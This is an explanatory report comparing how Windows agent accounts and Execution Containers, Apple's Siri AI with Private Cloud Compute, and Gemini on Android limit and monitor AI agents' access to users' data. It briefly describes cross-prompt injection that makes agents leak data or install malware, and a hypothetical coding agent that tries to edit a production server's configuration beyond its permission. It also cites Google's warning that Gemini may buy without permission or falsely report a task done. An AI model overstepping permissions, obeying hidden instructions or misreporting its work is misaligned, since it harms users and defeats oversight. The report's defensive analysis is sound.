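Users can follow Copilot Actions' progress and take over at any point. It "may request" their approval before a sensitive step. Microsoft does not list which steps count as sensitive, and "may" is much weaker than the principle that users approve all actions.

The main attraction of a separate desktop is that people can do something else while the agent works, so many won't be watching and would need a record to look at afterwards. Under Microsoft's principles, agents must be able to produce logs, and Windows should be able to check them against an audit log that reveals tampering. A separate account helps distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If they share an account, a file the agent deletes can look in the log like one the user deleted.

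So far, Microsoft has mostly described this record as a tool for companies, whose administrators can inspect the agent accounts' actions in the usual Windows event logs. Home versions of Windows also have event logs, but these are long technical lists that few people open. Microsoft's support page for the preview describes no simple history that would show a home user, for example, that an agent had opened 40 documents and changed two.

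### Microsoft's warnings and the objection to them

Microsoft warns on its support page that AI models "may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warns of what it calls cross-prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or on the screen could override the user's instructions and make an agent send out private data or install malicious software. It recommends that people understand these risks before they enable an agent.

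TechRadar was not reassured and wondered whether Microsoft's habit of introducing bugs into Windows would extend to agents. It advised anyone in doubt to avoid them. The objection is that a company should not ship a feature it calls risky and then leave its customers to bear the risk.

This objection seems too strong for the preview, which is off by default and tested by volunteers. Microsoft also built the separate account and workspace because of these risks. But most people can't judge how likely an agent is to obey a hidden instruction, so a warning would be a poor substitute for protection in a general release.

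The separate account also gives only partial protection against the attack that Microsoft warns about. An agent with access to the six folders can read the user's documents, and if it can also use a web browser, it can send them to someone. A hidden instruction in a downloaded file could cause it to do so. The account limits the damage by keeping the agent out of most of the rest of the user's profile, but for many people the documents are the most private things on the PC.

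### Prompts for ordinary programs

Agent accounts restrict only the agents that use them. People can download an agent that runs as an ordinary desktop program, with all the user's rights. User Transparency and Consent, which Microsoft announced on 9 February 2026, should eventually cover these agents as well.

Microsoft promised smartphone-style prompts for files, the camera and the microphone, as well as a prompt when an app tries to install other software that the user did not ask for. Users will be able to see what each app can access and revoke that access. The company plans to begin by showing users and administrators how apps and agents behave, and it says existing well-behaved apps will continue to work. A companion feature, Windows Baseline Security Mode, will by default run only properly signed apps, services and drivers, though users and administrators can make exceptions.

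Little of this seems to be in use. The February announcement gave no dates. The test version of 30 October has switches for desktop programs that fit the plan, but they do not cover files. The consent prompt for the six folders is older than the plan and applies to agents in their own accounts. An agent that someone runs as an ordinary program can therefore probably still open that person's files without a prompt from Windows.

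### Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of another kind of limit, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer can put a whole agent in a container, or only the riskier parts, such as plug-ins or code that a model has just written. A policy lists the files and network addresses that the contained software can use, and Windows enforces it.

The policy stays outside the container, so the agent can't give itself more access. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the general release on 7 October 2026, states, "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Instructions to a model are a much weaker safeguard, because the model may misread them or follow someone else's.

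Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced two kinds of isolation. One of them, process isolation, is quick and suits short jobs, like running a few lines of generated code. Holmwood's *MXC Internals* (2026) traced how the published code does this. In the version that Holmwood examines most closely, Windows starts the program in an AppContainer, an existing type of sandbox with its own security identity and almost no access to anything. MXC then grants the access that the policy allows. It creates the program in a suspended state and attaches the remaining limits, for instance on reading the clipboard or faking keystrokes, before letting it run, so the program never runs without restrictions.

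Session isolation is for longer work alongside the user and resembles the agent workspace. Windows creates a user account for the agent, shares the listed folders with it, runs the agent there and removes the account at the end. The agent cannot access the user's clipboard, input devices or desktop. Microsoft said the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which rules out agents that operate apps by clicking.

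Microsoft warned developers that some policies in the June preview were "overly permissive" and that nobody should treat the containers as security boundaries yet. On Windows, policies could not yet specify folders to block.

Holmwood found in the session isolation code that when a developer shared a folder with an agent, Windows also shared everything beneath it, so a policy that named the root of a drive would have opened the entire drive. Microsoft's programmers had added an emergency filter that dropped requests for drive roots and important system folders, but they acknowledged in code comments that it would miss the same folders under other names, such as shortened names or links. An agent could not exploit this gap by itself, because the developer makes the request, but a careless or dishonest developer could expose those folders to it.

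Microsoft had promised to fix the loose policies before a wider release. Holmwood studied the June code and described how the containers work without testing whether agents could escape them, so the study doesn't show how secure the October version is. Microsoft evidently wants stronger isolation for risky work. In June it was planning containers that run in very small virtual machines, and it cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

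### A coding agent and a server's settings

Microsoft's announcement works through an example. A developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent has to change the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the configuration of the production server, the machine that runs the live site, to understand how the site works there. It has no business changing that configuration. The policy would look roughly like this:

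| Resource | Can the agent read or use it? | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The website's code | Yes | Yes |
| Tools for building and testing | Yes | No |
| The production server's configuration | Yes | No |
| Anything else | No | No |

Now suppose the new version of the site won't start, and the agent works out that the fastest fix is to change one server setting. It runs a command in the container to edit the configuration file, but Windows blocks the edit because the policy allows only reading. The agent has to find another solution or ask the developer.

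This agent's plan goes beyond what the developer meant to allow and could take down the live site, even though nobody has attacked the agent and it is not disobeying instructions. The plan may be a sensible way to do its task. A container stops the edit whether it comes from a bad plan, a faulty plug-in or a hidden instruction, because Windows checks only what the program tries to do.

The announcement doesn't mention two limits of the example. Server configurations often contain passwords, so letting the agent read one can be dangerous if it can also contact any address on the internet. The policy therefore has to restrict network access too. A container also doesn't check the content the agent writes where it has permission to write, so a serious error in the website's code can still take the site down if someone publishes it.

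Somebody also has to write a policy that is strict enough to protect the user but loose enough for the agent to finish its work. A professional programmer can probably manage this for a single project. According to Microsoft's announcement, developers and IT administrators write the policies, so people who install a contained agent at home presumably get whatever policy its developer wrote. In the terms that Android's designers use, the developer and the platform have both consented, but the user may never have seen the policy.

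### What companies get and what home users get

Most of the detailed controls are for companies. Administrators use Microsoft's Intune to manage an organisation's devices, Entra to manage identities, and Agent 365 to find and supervise agents. Microsoft offers Agent 365 to commercial customers.

| | Home user | Company administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent features | Turns them on or off for one PC, with an administrator account | Turns them on or off for groups of PCs |
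| Files | Allows or refuses all six folders for each agent | Can also set file rules for containers, as Intune gains this ability |
| Connectors | Enables them for each agent | Controls access to the registry and can relax the checks for developers |
| Activity | Watches the agent and takes over | Can also inspect the agent accounts' event logs |
| Unwanted agents | Removes them by hand | Can have Intune detect them and cut the PC off from company data |

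Several of the company controls are very new. When Microsoft released Execution Containers in October, it said only that Intune policies for them would come "soon" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*). By 20 November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) was introducing those policies to administrators.

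According to Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, if Intune finds an unapproved agent on a PC, it marks the PC as breaking company rules, and Entra then blocks that PC from company data. Companies already use the same mechanism for PCs that have an outdated version of Windows or no disk encryption. Burgerhout notes that this control is still in preview, as is nearly everything else in Microsoft's November announcements about managing devices.

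Home users do get one protection that needs no administrator. Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus software in Windows, now scans for hidden instructions and other attacks on agents, including for consumers who use it as their main antivirus program. This can reduce the danger but not remove it, because Defender can block only the attacks it detects.

Administrators can forbid an agent or read its logs. Both controls protect the company's data, but neither gives employees more say over what an agent does with their own files. One of Microsoft's principles is that administrators should have no special access to an agent that works for somebody else, but Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcements how this fits with letting administrators read the logs.

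### What Copilot gained in October 2026

At the event on 7 October, Microsoft also presented new Copilot abilities, called "hybrid intelligence" because they combine models on the PC with larger ones in the cloud. Chen (2026) describes them in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*. With permission, Copilot can read files and recent activity on the PC, so a user can ask about a half-finished report without pasting it in. It can organise files, look for faults in the PC and repair some of them. It can also write a Windows app from a single request. A mode called Autopilot uses the same abilities to work in the background.

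Microsoft announced these abilities before they were generally available. Millward (2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*) expected an experimental preview in October, and Microsoft said it would release them on Copilot+ PCs over the coming months. In mid-November, the company showed Copilot diagnosing a PC problem. Endicott (2026, *Copilot is about to become Windows 11’s AI tech support*) could see the appeal, but Allan (2026, *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'*) reported a lot of public scorn.

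Only some of what Copilot does clearly runs under the limits Microsoft has built. Chen reports that any code Copilot generates runs inside an Execution Container. That doesn't establish whether Copilot also works in a container, or under a separate agent account, when it moves files or repairs a fault.

Microsoft's other statements leave this unclear. At the October event, it promised that agents would have identities and permissions separate from the user's. But Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, where its tools and code "can run inside containers" and human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow". If Copilot works the same way, it could act with the user's full rights outside a container. According to research that Chen cites, Copilot in Microsoft 365, the company's office software, already often inherits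 those rights.

The difference matters most for Autopilot. A mistake in a generated app stays in its container, but a background assistant that organises a folder badly changes the user's real files, and the user may not notice for weeks.

### Booking the ride from a PC

Suppose the user asks Copilot Actions, as Microsoft described it for the preview, to find the friend's address in the encrypted chat and book a ride there. Chat programs normally store their messages in a part of the user's profile outside the six folders, so the agent can't read them there. If the chat program is installed for all users, the agent may be able to start it, but it opens under the agent's account, where nobody has signed in to the program.

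The user could sign in to the chat for the agent, but the agent might then see all their conversations. Copying the address into the request would be easier and much safer. The friend's other messages would then stay private, though mostly as a side effect of a design that protects the user's files.

The agent then opens the ride company's website in a browser on its own desktop, and the user briefly takes over to sign in. The agent enters the address and chooses a car, and it may ask for approval before it pays. The user can take control if they see a mistake before the agent places the order.

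Traces of the sign-in could remain in the agent's browser if Windows does not delete the agent's profile. Microsoft has acknowledged a bug that left some of these profiles on company PCs.

An agent that runs as an ordinary program could do the whole job with less help. It runs with the user's rights on the user's desktop, so it can look through the chat already open there, along with the friend's other messages. The new Copilot might also be able to do the job, if the "recent activity" it can read includes the contents of a chat window.

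## Siri AI on the iPhone and Mac

Siri AI works with the apps on an iPhone or Mac as their owner has set them up, so it doesn't need a separate sign-in, whereas an agent with its own Windows account can't use a chat program until somebody signs in to it there. Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026 as a replacement for its old voice assistant and released it with iOS 27 in September. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models and on Macs with Apple processors, but Apple doesn't offer it on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

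### Finding things and acting on them

Siri AI's personal index is Spotlight, the search feature of Apple's operating systems. Apple overhauled it to search by meaning, much as Recall does. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists requests it should handle, such as finding the door code a friend texted or the lease a landlord emailed last month.

Spotlight indexes only the content that apps give it, whereas Recall captures whatever is on the screen. Apple's own apps, including Mail, Messages and Photos, already supply their content. Apple (2026) says that Siri can also use content from other companies' apps when their developers integrate them with Spotlight. If a chat app's developer chooses not to, the app's messages stay out of the index, even if they have appeared on the screen.

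Siri can still read those messages through onscreen awareness. When the user calls up Siri and asks about something on the display, Siri can read the text and analyse the images there. This lets people say "Summarize this" or "Can you give me directions here?" without explaining what "this" or "here" refers to. On a Mac, they can also press a keyboard shortcut, select part of the display and type a question about it.

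Siri changes things in an app through actions that the developer provides using App Intents, which Gadget Hacks describes as a framework for linking an app's actions and content to Siri and other system features. A calendar app might offer one action for creating an event and another for moving it. Copilot Actions can click any button it finds, but Siri depends on what the developer has prepared, so it can use only "some apps" on the user's behalf, according to MacRumors. This makes Siri less flexible but gives developers some control over what an assistant can do in their apps.

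When a user says, "Send all the photos from today to Eric," the system orchestrator, which connects Siri's components, has to find the photos in the Spotlight index, work out who Eric is, and look in what Apple calls the App Toolbox for an action that can send them. A model interprets the request and decides how to use what the orchestrator finds.

Apple says that the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device. The index itself stays on the phone, but the text of messages can still leave it. If a larger model on a server has to interpret a message that Siri found in the index, the phone must send that model the text.

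### One switch and many sources

Access starts with Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features as a whole. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), people who enable it on a supported device get Siri AI. Most of the rest is then on by default:

| Access | What makes it available | What the app's developer could decide at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Content in the index | Turning on Siri AI | Whether to give the app's content to Spotlight |
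| Content on the screen | Turning on Siri AI, then asking about the screen | Nothing |
| Actions in the app | Turning on Siri AI | Which actions to offer |

An ordinary iPhone app must ask separately for access to the user's contacts, photos and calendar. Siri AI can search all three after a single decision, which the user may have made mainly to get a better voice assistant. The user did consent, but to so much at once that it is hard to tell what they wanted Siri to read.

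People may also use Siri AI without meaning to, because Apple has merged it with the search screen. Someone who swipes down to look for an app or a phone number, as they have done for years, now also invokes Siri (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*). Klosowski, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepts that the new Siri is far more powerful than the old one and arguably more useful, but it also has deeper access to what is on the phone.

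It is less clear what happens to the text Siri reads from the screen. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, writes that such assistants capture and store it, and complains that their makers document them so poorly that Signal's developers spent months investigating how they work. An earlier EFF article made a similar complaint about how assistants handle notifications from secure chats. EFF's staff read deep into Apple's and Google's documentation and still could not establish the features' privacy practices as clearly as they wanted.

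### What happens when a request leaves the phone

Private Cloud Compute has been running since 2024 and handles requests too complex for the phone. End-to-end encryption can't protect such a request the way it protects a chat, because the model on the server has to read the request to answer it.

Companies that run AI services usually promise not to misuse what their servers read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that such promises are hard to check and easy to break by accident. An engineer who is trying to fix an outage may switch on extra logging and record thousands of private requests. Apple therefore tried to build servers on which its own staff could not do this. A request goes through five steps:

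1. The phone puts together a request, which consists of the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. The prompt can include personal data, such as the text of a message.
2. The phone asks for a server. A program in the data centre that distributes the work suggests a few that are probably free. It doesn't know whose phone is asking.
3. The phone checks these servers. Each needs a valid certificate for its hardware and an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. If that software is not in a public log, the phone won't use the server.
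4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the chosen servers can read it, and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address. A single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the user's data.

The second and fourth steps protect against an attacker who has taken control of one server and wants a particular person's data. The attacker can't easily direct that person's requests to that server, because the system assigns servers without identifying users. The attacker would have to break into much more of the system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

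The deletion in the last step relies on the design of the servers as well as on the program that performs it. The servers have no general-purpose log where data could end up by mistake, and no remote login for staff. They also encrypt their storage with a random key and discard that key at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

These rules are much stricter than the old Siri's. The pre-iOS 27 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* allowed the company to use transcripts of requests to improve its products and to keep a small reviewed sample for more than two years.

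The promise to keep nothing covers only the servers. The Siri app saves past conversations so that people can return to them, and syncs them across their devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A message that the server deleted within seconds may remain in Siri's saved answer on the user's phone, tablet and laptop.

*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) notes that nothing on the screen shows whether a Siri request stayed on the phone or went to a server. Users can check afterwards in the Apple Intelligence Report, which has been in the privacy settings since iOS 18. It lets them export a file of the requests that their phone sent to Private Cloud Compute in the past 15 minutes or the past seven days. Home users of Windows agents have no activity log as direct as this. But the export is a technical file that few people will ever open, and it only shows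 them requests that have already left the phone.

### How outsiders can check the servers

Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect a server's software. But he said publishing the specifications at least lets researchers and regulators test Apple's claims on their behalf.

Attestation makes this possible by letting others check that the server is running the same program researchers have studied. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a certificate stating which code is running. An auditor can compare the certificate with the fingerprints of the published code, and the phone can make a similar comparison before it sends anything.

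Apple records the fingerprint of every version of its server software in a log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It also publishes the software and a small part of the source code. SecurityWeek also describes a detailed security guide and a research environment that lets people run the server software on their own Mac.

The time Apple has to publish its software weakens this somewhat. Apple must log a new version before phones will trust it, but has up to 90 days to publish the software. During that time, outsiders can see that something has changed but may not be able to examine it.

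Outside research has already found at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a path traversal, a bug that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The servers were less secure than the design suggested, but someone outside Apple could find the problem and had a good reason to report it.

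Researchers at home can't check the physical machines. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing the servers, and an outside observer monitors the later checks. Apple (2026) also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's account of its controls over how servers enter the system. The report covers the year to 30 April 2026, before Apple announced that some of the servers would be Google's.

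### Google's models and Google's data centres

Google has two roles in Siri AI. It helped Apple to build the models, and it provides some of the computers that run them.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company built a new generation of its own models using the technologies behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models. NVIDIA, which makes the processors that some of these models run on, credits the models to Apple and Google jointly. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that the largest model comes from a special version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and that Apple pays about $1 billion a year for the licence. Siri AI therefore relies substantially on Gemini technology, but it does not send users' questions to Google's Gemini app, and Apple's executives have distinguished the arrangement from Google's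 consumer AI services.

The smaller models run on the device, and the larger ones run on servers in Apple's own data centres. For the most demanding work, which Apple says includes complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use", Apple now also uses NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud, Google's service for renting out computers. The tasks in which Siri AI acts most like an agent are therefore among the most likely to run in Google's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still uses its own servers alongside Google's, and that the companies have not disclosed which of Google's regions are involved.

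Apple says the same five requirements apply in both companies' data centres, but it has to meet them differently at Google because it didn't make the hardware. There it relies partly on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to whoever operates the machine. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the system. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also controls the software, and its devices send data only to software it has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who both work for Google, write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built the serving platform together.

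Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and an experiment described by Miller gives reason for that caution. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to various AI providers and waited for someone to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then cut off three of them, apparently including one that runs models only on protected hardware. The case didn't involve Apple, and the secrets may have leaked outside the protected machines, but it suggests that a "confidential computing" label doesn't prove that prompts are safe.

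The Google servers also began with weaker assurances than Apple's. Apple said in June that the Google servers would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Scientific American concluded that, until outsiders could inspect the new arrangement, people would largely have to rely on Apple's word that it was secure.

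### Who decides how private a message is

Signal's objection would still apply even if every part of this worked. Whittaker, who heads Signal, writes that confidential computing is "not a complete solution" because it lets providers decide whether to offer privacy guarantees and how far those guarantees go.

According to Apple's own description, the company decides which requests need a server, what the phone may include in them and which server software is trustworthy. It could change any of these in an update. The public log would show researchers that the server software had changed, but it would not give Signal or its users a way to refuse the change. The log also doesn't cover what the phone sends.

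*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) starts from people's expectation that the content of a secure chat stays private to the participants. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a computer that confidential computing uses.) A server that reads the chat is not a participant, even if it deletes the content afterwards.

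Apple compares its design with the usual cloud service, where users have to trust the operator's policy and every administrator. The comparison is convincing, because few companies have limited their own access to users' data so thoroughly or paid outsiders to look for ways around the limits. Apple also implies that the realistic alternative is worse. People want help that a phone's own model can't give, and if Apple didn't offer it, many would paste their messages into an ordinary chatbot, whose operator might keep them.

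It could also reply that recipients have always been free to share what they receive, so a friend who can forward a message should be able to show it to Siri. But people know when they are forwarding a message. When they ask Siri a question about an open chat, they may not know that the text has left the phone, since the screen doesn't show it.

Apple and Signal are mostly arguing about different things. Apple has a good answer to the worry that its staff, Google or a hacker will read the message on the server. Signal's concern is who decides whether the message goes there at all, and more secure servers can't settle that. Whittaker therefore asks for an easy, well-documented way for developers to keep their apps' data from AI systems without making the apps work less well, and for proper technical documentation of how those systems handle data. Apple could provide both without changing Private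 Cloud Compute.

### EFF's campaign and the Excluded Apps setting

EFF had been asking for this kind of control since earlier in 2026, in a campaign called Encrypt It Already. It wanted an easily understood setting that would let users keep the operating system's AI out of a particular app, even if they lost some features.

Older versions of iOS had switches for individual apps. One of them, "Learn from this App", controlled whether an app could contribute information to personalise Siri, and Intego described it as well hidden. With Siri AI, users could keep an app's content out of Siri's searches by turning off "Show Content in Search" for that app. But blocking Siri AI from an app meant turning off several such switches, and none of them stopped onscreen awareness, so the only sure way to prevent Siri from reading a chat on the screen was to turn off Siri AI altogether.

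Apple changed this on 26 October with iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) announced in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that the new setting met one of the campaign's demands. Users can add the apps they want to protect to a list called Excluded Apps, under Siri in the settings. Siri AI can then no longer access those apps' content, and onscreen awareness stops working in them. According to Apple's release notes for the iPhone and the iPad, the setting also governs search and suggestions.

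Someone who excludes Messages can't ask Siri to read a text aloud or reply to it while they are driving. EFF regards losing features like these as a sign that the setting works. That seems right, because an assistant needs access to a message to read it aloud.

Excluded Apps is simpler than most of the controls on Windows. A user can protect one app without giving up the assistant, while the Windows preview makes an agent's access to six folders all or nothing. Evans (2026), in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, recommends it for sensitive work emails and plans for a surprise party, so it isn't only for people with unusual secrets. But it has several limits:

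- It is an opt-out. Siri AI can use an app until the user thinks of adding it to the list, and most people will probably never open the list.
- It covers whole apps. A user can't exclude one conversation, or let Siri send messages without also letting it read them.
- Only the phone's owner can use it. The developer of a chat app can't put the app on the list for everyone, which is partly why Signal began blocking screenshots on iOS 27 in November.
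- It has no effect on anybody else's phone. If one member of a group excludes the chat app, Siri AI can still read the same conversation for another member.
- It doesn't let people keep Siri AI but confine it to the phone. EFF wants Apple to add this option, and points to Samsung, which offered something similar for its own AI features.

The same update also gave Siri AI access to voicemails, photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, and the history and reading list of Apple's Safari browser. It can also recall its past conversations with the user. For people who installed iOS 27.2 and never looked at the new list, the assistant now had more access than before.

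That last addition may leave a gap. If a user asks Siri about a chat and excludes the chat app the next day, Siri's earlier answer may still be in the saved conversations. Apple doesn't explain in its release notes whether Siri can keep using it.

### Booking the ride with Siri AI

The friend's address is in an encrypted chat on the user's iPhone, and the user asks Siri to find it and book a ride there. If the chat app's developer has integrated it with Spotlight, Siri can search the index for the message. If not, the user can open the chat and say "Book me a ride there". Siri then reads the address from the screen, along with any other visible messages. Neither way requires a new sign-in, so this is much easier than the same errand with Copilot Actions.

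Siri can book the car only if the ride company has made booking available through App Intents. If the company offers less, such as opening its app with a destination filled in, the user has to finish the booking.

The phone may be able to handle all this by itself. But Apple built its servers at Google for this kind of work, which involves using tools in several steps, so the friend's address could well pass through a Google data centre. If the system works as Apple describes, nobody at either company can read the address, and the server deletes it right after handling the request. The user won't notice any of this unless they export the report.

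The address may last longest in the Siri app. If Siri repeats it in an answer, it becomes part of a conversation that iCloud copies to the user's other devices. That conversation would still contain the address even if the friend deleted the original message or set it to disappear.

If the user has excluded the chat app, Siri can't find the address. The user can still paste the address into the request, as they could with Copilot Actions.

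## Gemini on Android

Siri AI uses actions that app developers have prepared, and Copilot Actions clicks and types in apps as a person would. Gemini on Android does both. It calls prepared actions through a system named AppFunctions. Where an app offers none, Gemini may be able to operate the app itself, which Google calls screen automation. It can also read what is on the display, or screen context in Google's terms. The three routes differ most in who has to agree:

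| Route | What the user decides | What the app's developer decides | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Whether Gemini may use the app | Which functions to offer, if any | Android 16 or later, in apps that offer functions |
| Screen automation | Always allow, ask every time or refuse | Nothing that Google describes | A few phone models in the US and Korea, in selected apps |
| Screen context | Whether Gemini may use text and screenshots from the screen | Nothing, unless the app blocks the capture | Apps in general, for people who use Gemini in English |

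### AppFunctions

An app function is something an app can do on request, such as creating a note or playing a song. The developer describes each function, and Android lists it in a registry on the phone, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. If the user wants a reminder to pick up a package at five, Gemini finds a suitable function in a task app and fills in the title, time and place. The function itself runs on the phone.

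The developer also decides how much data an assistant receives. In one of Google's examples, a user wants Gemini to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The email app's search function returns summaries of the matching messages, so Gemini doesn't need the whole mailbox. A careless developer could write a function that returns far more.

An assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and use other apps' functions. Users can't grant it. Android gives it only to authorised system assistants, and a configurable list determines which agents qualify, according to Liao's (2025) note on a code change, *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags*. An assistant downloaded from an app store can't get the permission, even if the user trusts it. European regulators are interested in this kind of unequal access.

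Developers could once block Gemini while still serving other parts of Android. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) describes two permissions in an early version of Android 16. The phone's default assistant held the ordinary permission, and Android System Intelligence, a system component, held a "trusted" one. An app could refuse every caller that had only the ordinary permission.

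Google's current overview mentions only the ordinary permission. A developer can still decline to offer a function or disable one that the app already offers. But according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, from Android 17 the system leaves the caller's name blank, so an app no longer learns which assistant is calling. Google advises developers to treat all callers alike so that users get predictable results. The blank name also stops an app from favouring one company's assistant, but it prevents a developer from accepting calls from a trusted assistant while refusing those from a distrusted one.

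For Gemini, developers must also decide whether to submit their app to Google through a developer preview. Until the connection is published, only testers they have listed can use it. In May 2026, Google was still limiting this process to a private group of trusted testers, though a few integrations were already public. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), by Google's head of Android product development for developers, describes one with Samsung's photo app. A user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, view them in Gemini and send them to a friend in the same conversation. Gemini could also use some calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

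Users connect and disconnect apps in Gemini's settings. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), they can also choose how often Gemini asks before it acts: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". "Allow for this chat" is useful because the permission ends roughly when the task does. The Windows preview has no option between asking every time and allowing an agent permanently.

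These settings belong to Gemini, but Android may eventually get its own. A copy of Android's source code hosted by the e Foundation contains a switch for settings screens and request dialogs about access to app functions. If Google turns it on, Android could ask for consent itself, and users would depend less on each assistant's maker to do so.

Users see little of what functions do, because the app and the assistant communicate in the background. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* praises the speed but raises concerns about the lack of manual checks. If Gemini picks the wrong contact, the user may find out only from the result.

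### Screen automation

Most apps have no functions for Gemini to call. Gemini can open some of these apps and operate them through their screens. McCullough tells developers that this requires no work or code from them. Google chooses the apps, and the user gives permission. The developer's consent is not part of the process, at least as Google describes it.

The first time Gemini needs screen automation, it asks for permission to read and operate other apps' screens. Users can later choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow", according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. If an app is available as a connected app, Gemini uses that connection and screen automation doesn't work there. A developer may therefore be able to prevent screen automation in their app by building a connection, though this takes a lot of work.

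Gemini runs the app in what Google calls a virtual phone environment on the device. As with the separate desktop on Windows, the user can keep working while it does so. Unlike a Windows agent, Gemini can carry out a request such as "reorder my last coffee", so it evidently works with the user's existing account and order history. The virtual phone does more to keep Gemini from interrupting the user than to limit its access to the user's accounts and data.

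Google also says Gemini is "designed to" stay within the apps and actions that matter for the task. Google doesn't explain on its help page whether Android would stop Gemini from opening an unrelated app or whether Gemini is only supposed to avoid opening one.

**Watching and stopping.** A notification shows that a task is running. Tapping it opens a live view of the virtual phone, with a button to take control. The user can stop the task from the notification or the chat. If the user stops it partway through, some effects remain, such as a pizza in the shopping cart.

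Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over when an app needs a password or payment details, when a transaction is ready to complete, or when a task requires signing in or creating an account. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before other steps, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. These lists are more specific than Microsoft's statement that Copilot Actions may ask before sensitive steps, but the commitment is about as weak. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, add the wrong quantity or report that it has finished when it hasn't.

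Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, and that monitoring it is the most important protection. As with Copilot Actions, many people won't be watching. Gemini's handover to the user before payment is a more realistic protection, because users only have to check once, at the point where a mistake starts to cost money.

In June 2026, Google's help page listed only the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro, Pixel 10 Pro XL and Samsung Galaxy S26 series. Users had to be adults in the US or Korea with a personal Google account, and in Korea the feature worked only on the Samsung phones. It was in English and covered selected apps for rides, food delivery and groceries. Google was still rolling it out, so the list may have grown since.

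Android limits automation more firmly for employers than for individuals. Android 17 prevents automation inside a work profile, the part of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*. On company-owned phones, administrators can also disable automation in the employee's personal profile.

### Screen context

Gemini users previously had to tap an "Ask about screen" button before the assistant would look at the display. Google made this automatic in December 2025, as Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025) reported. When Intelligent Screen Context is on, Gemini infers from the user's question whether it should look at the screen.

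Gemini can easily infer that a question is about the screen when someone asks what the image on it shows. With a vaguer question, such as "What should I reply?", it has to guess, and it might read a screen the user wasn't thinking of. The tap was a small nuisance, but it let the user decide about each screen, whereas now they decide once, in the settings.

Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes two switches, one for whether Gemini can use text from the screen and one for whether it can use a screenshot. Android Authority noted before the release that Android has a separate setting for the assistant's access to screenshots, so a careful user would check both menus.

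Gemini also offers shortcuts when the user opens it over certain apps, videos or files. Tapping one uploads what is on the screen or in the file. All except "Ask about…" send the content immediately, without waiting for the user to type anything, unless the user holds down a shortcut and turns off automatic sending.

App developers take no part in this. By default, an assistant can read an app's screen unless the app blocks it, as Signal now does on Android when it detects an attempt.

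Users may learn only afterwards that Gemini has read their screen. BGR's *Future Gemini Updates Could Help The AI Decide When To Look* described a pre-release version that showed users a message that Gemini had automatically referred to the screen, with a link to the setting. Such a message is helpful for next time, but it appears after the screenshot has been taken.

### Indicators and a history of agents

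Android already shows a small indicator when an app uses the camera or microphone. In May 2026, Google announced a similar indicator for agents, called Halo, in *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*. It is meant to appear at the top of any screen and show an agent's progress. That month, Google also promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would list which AI assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used.

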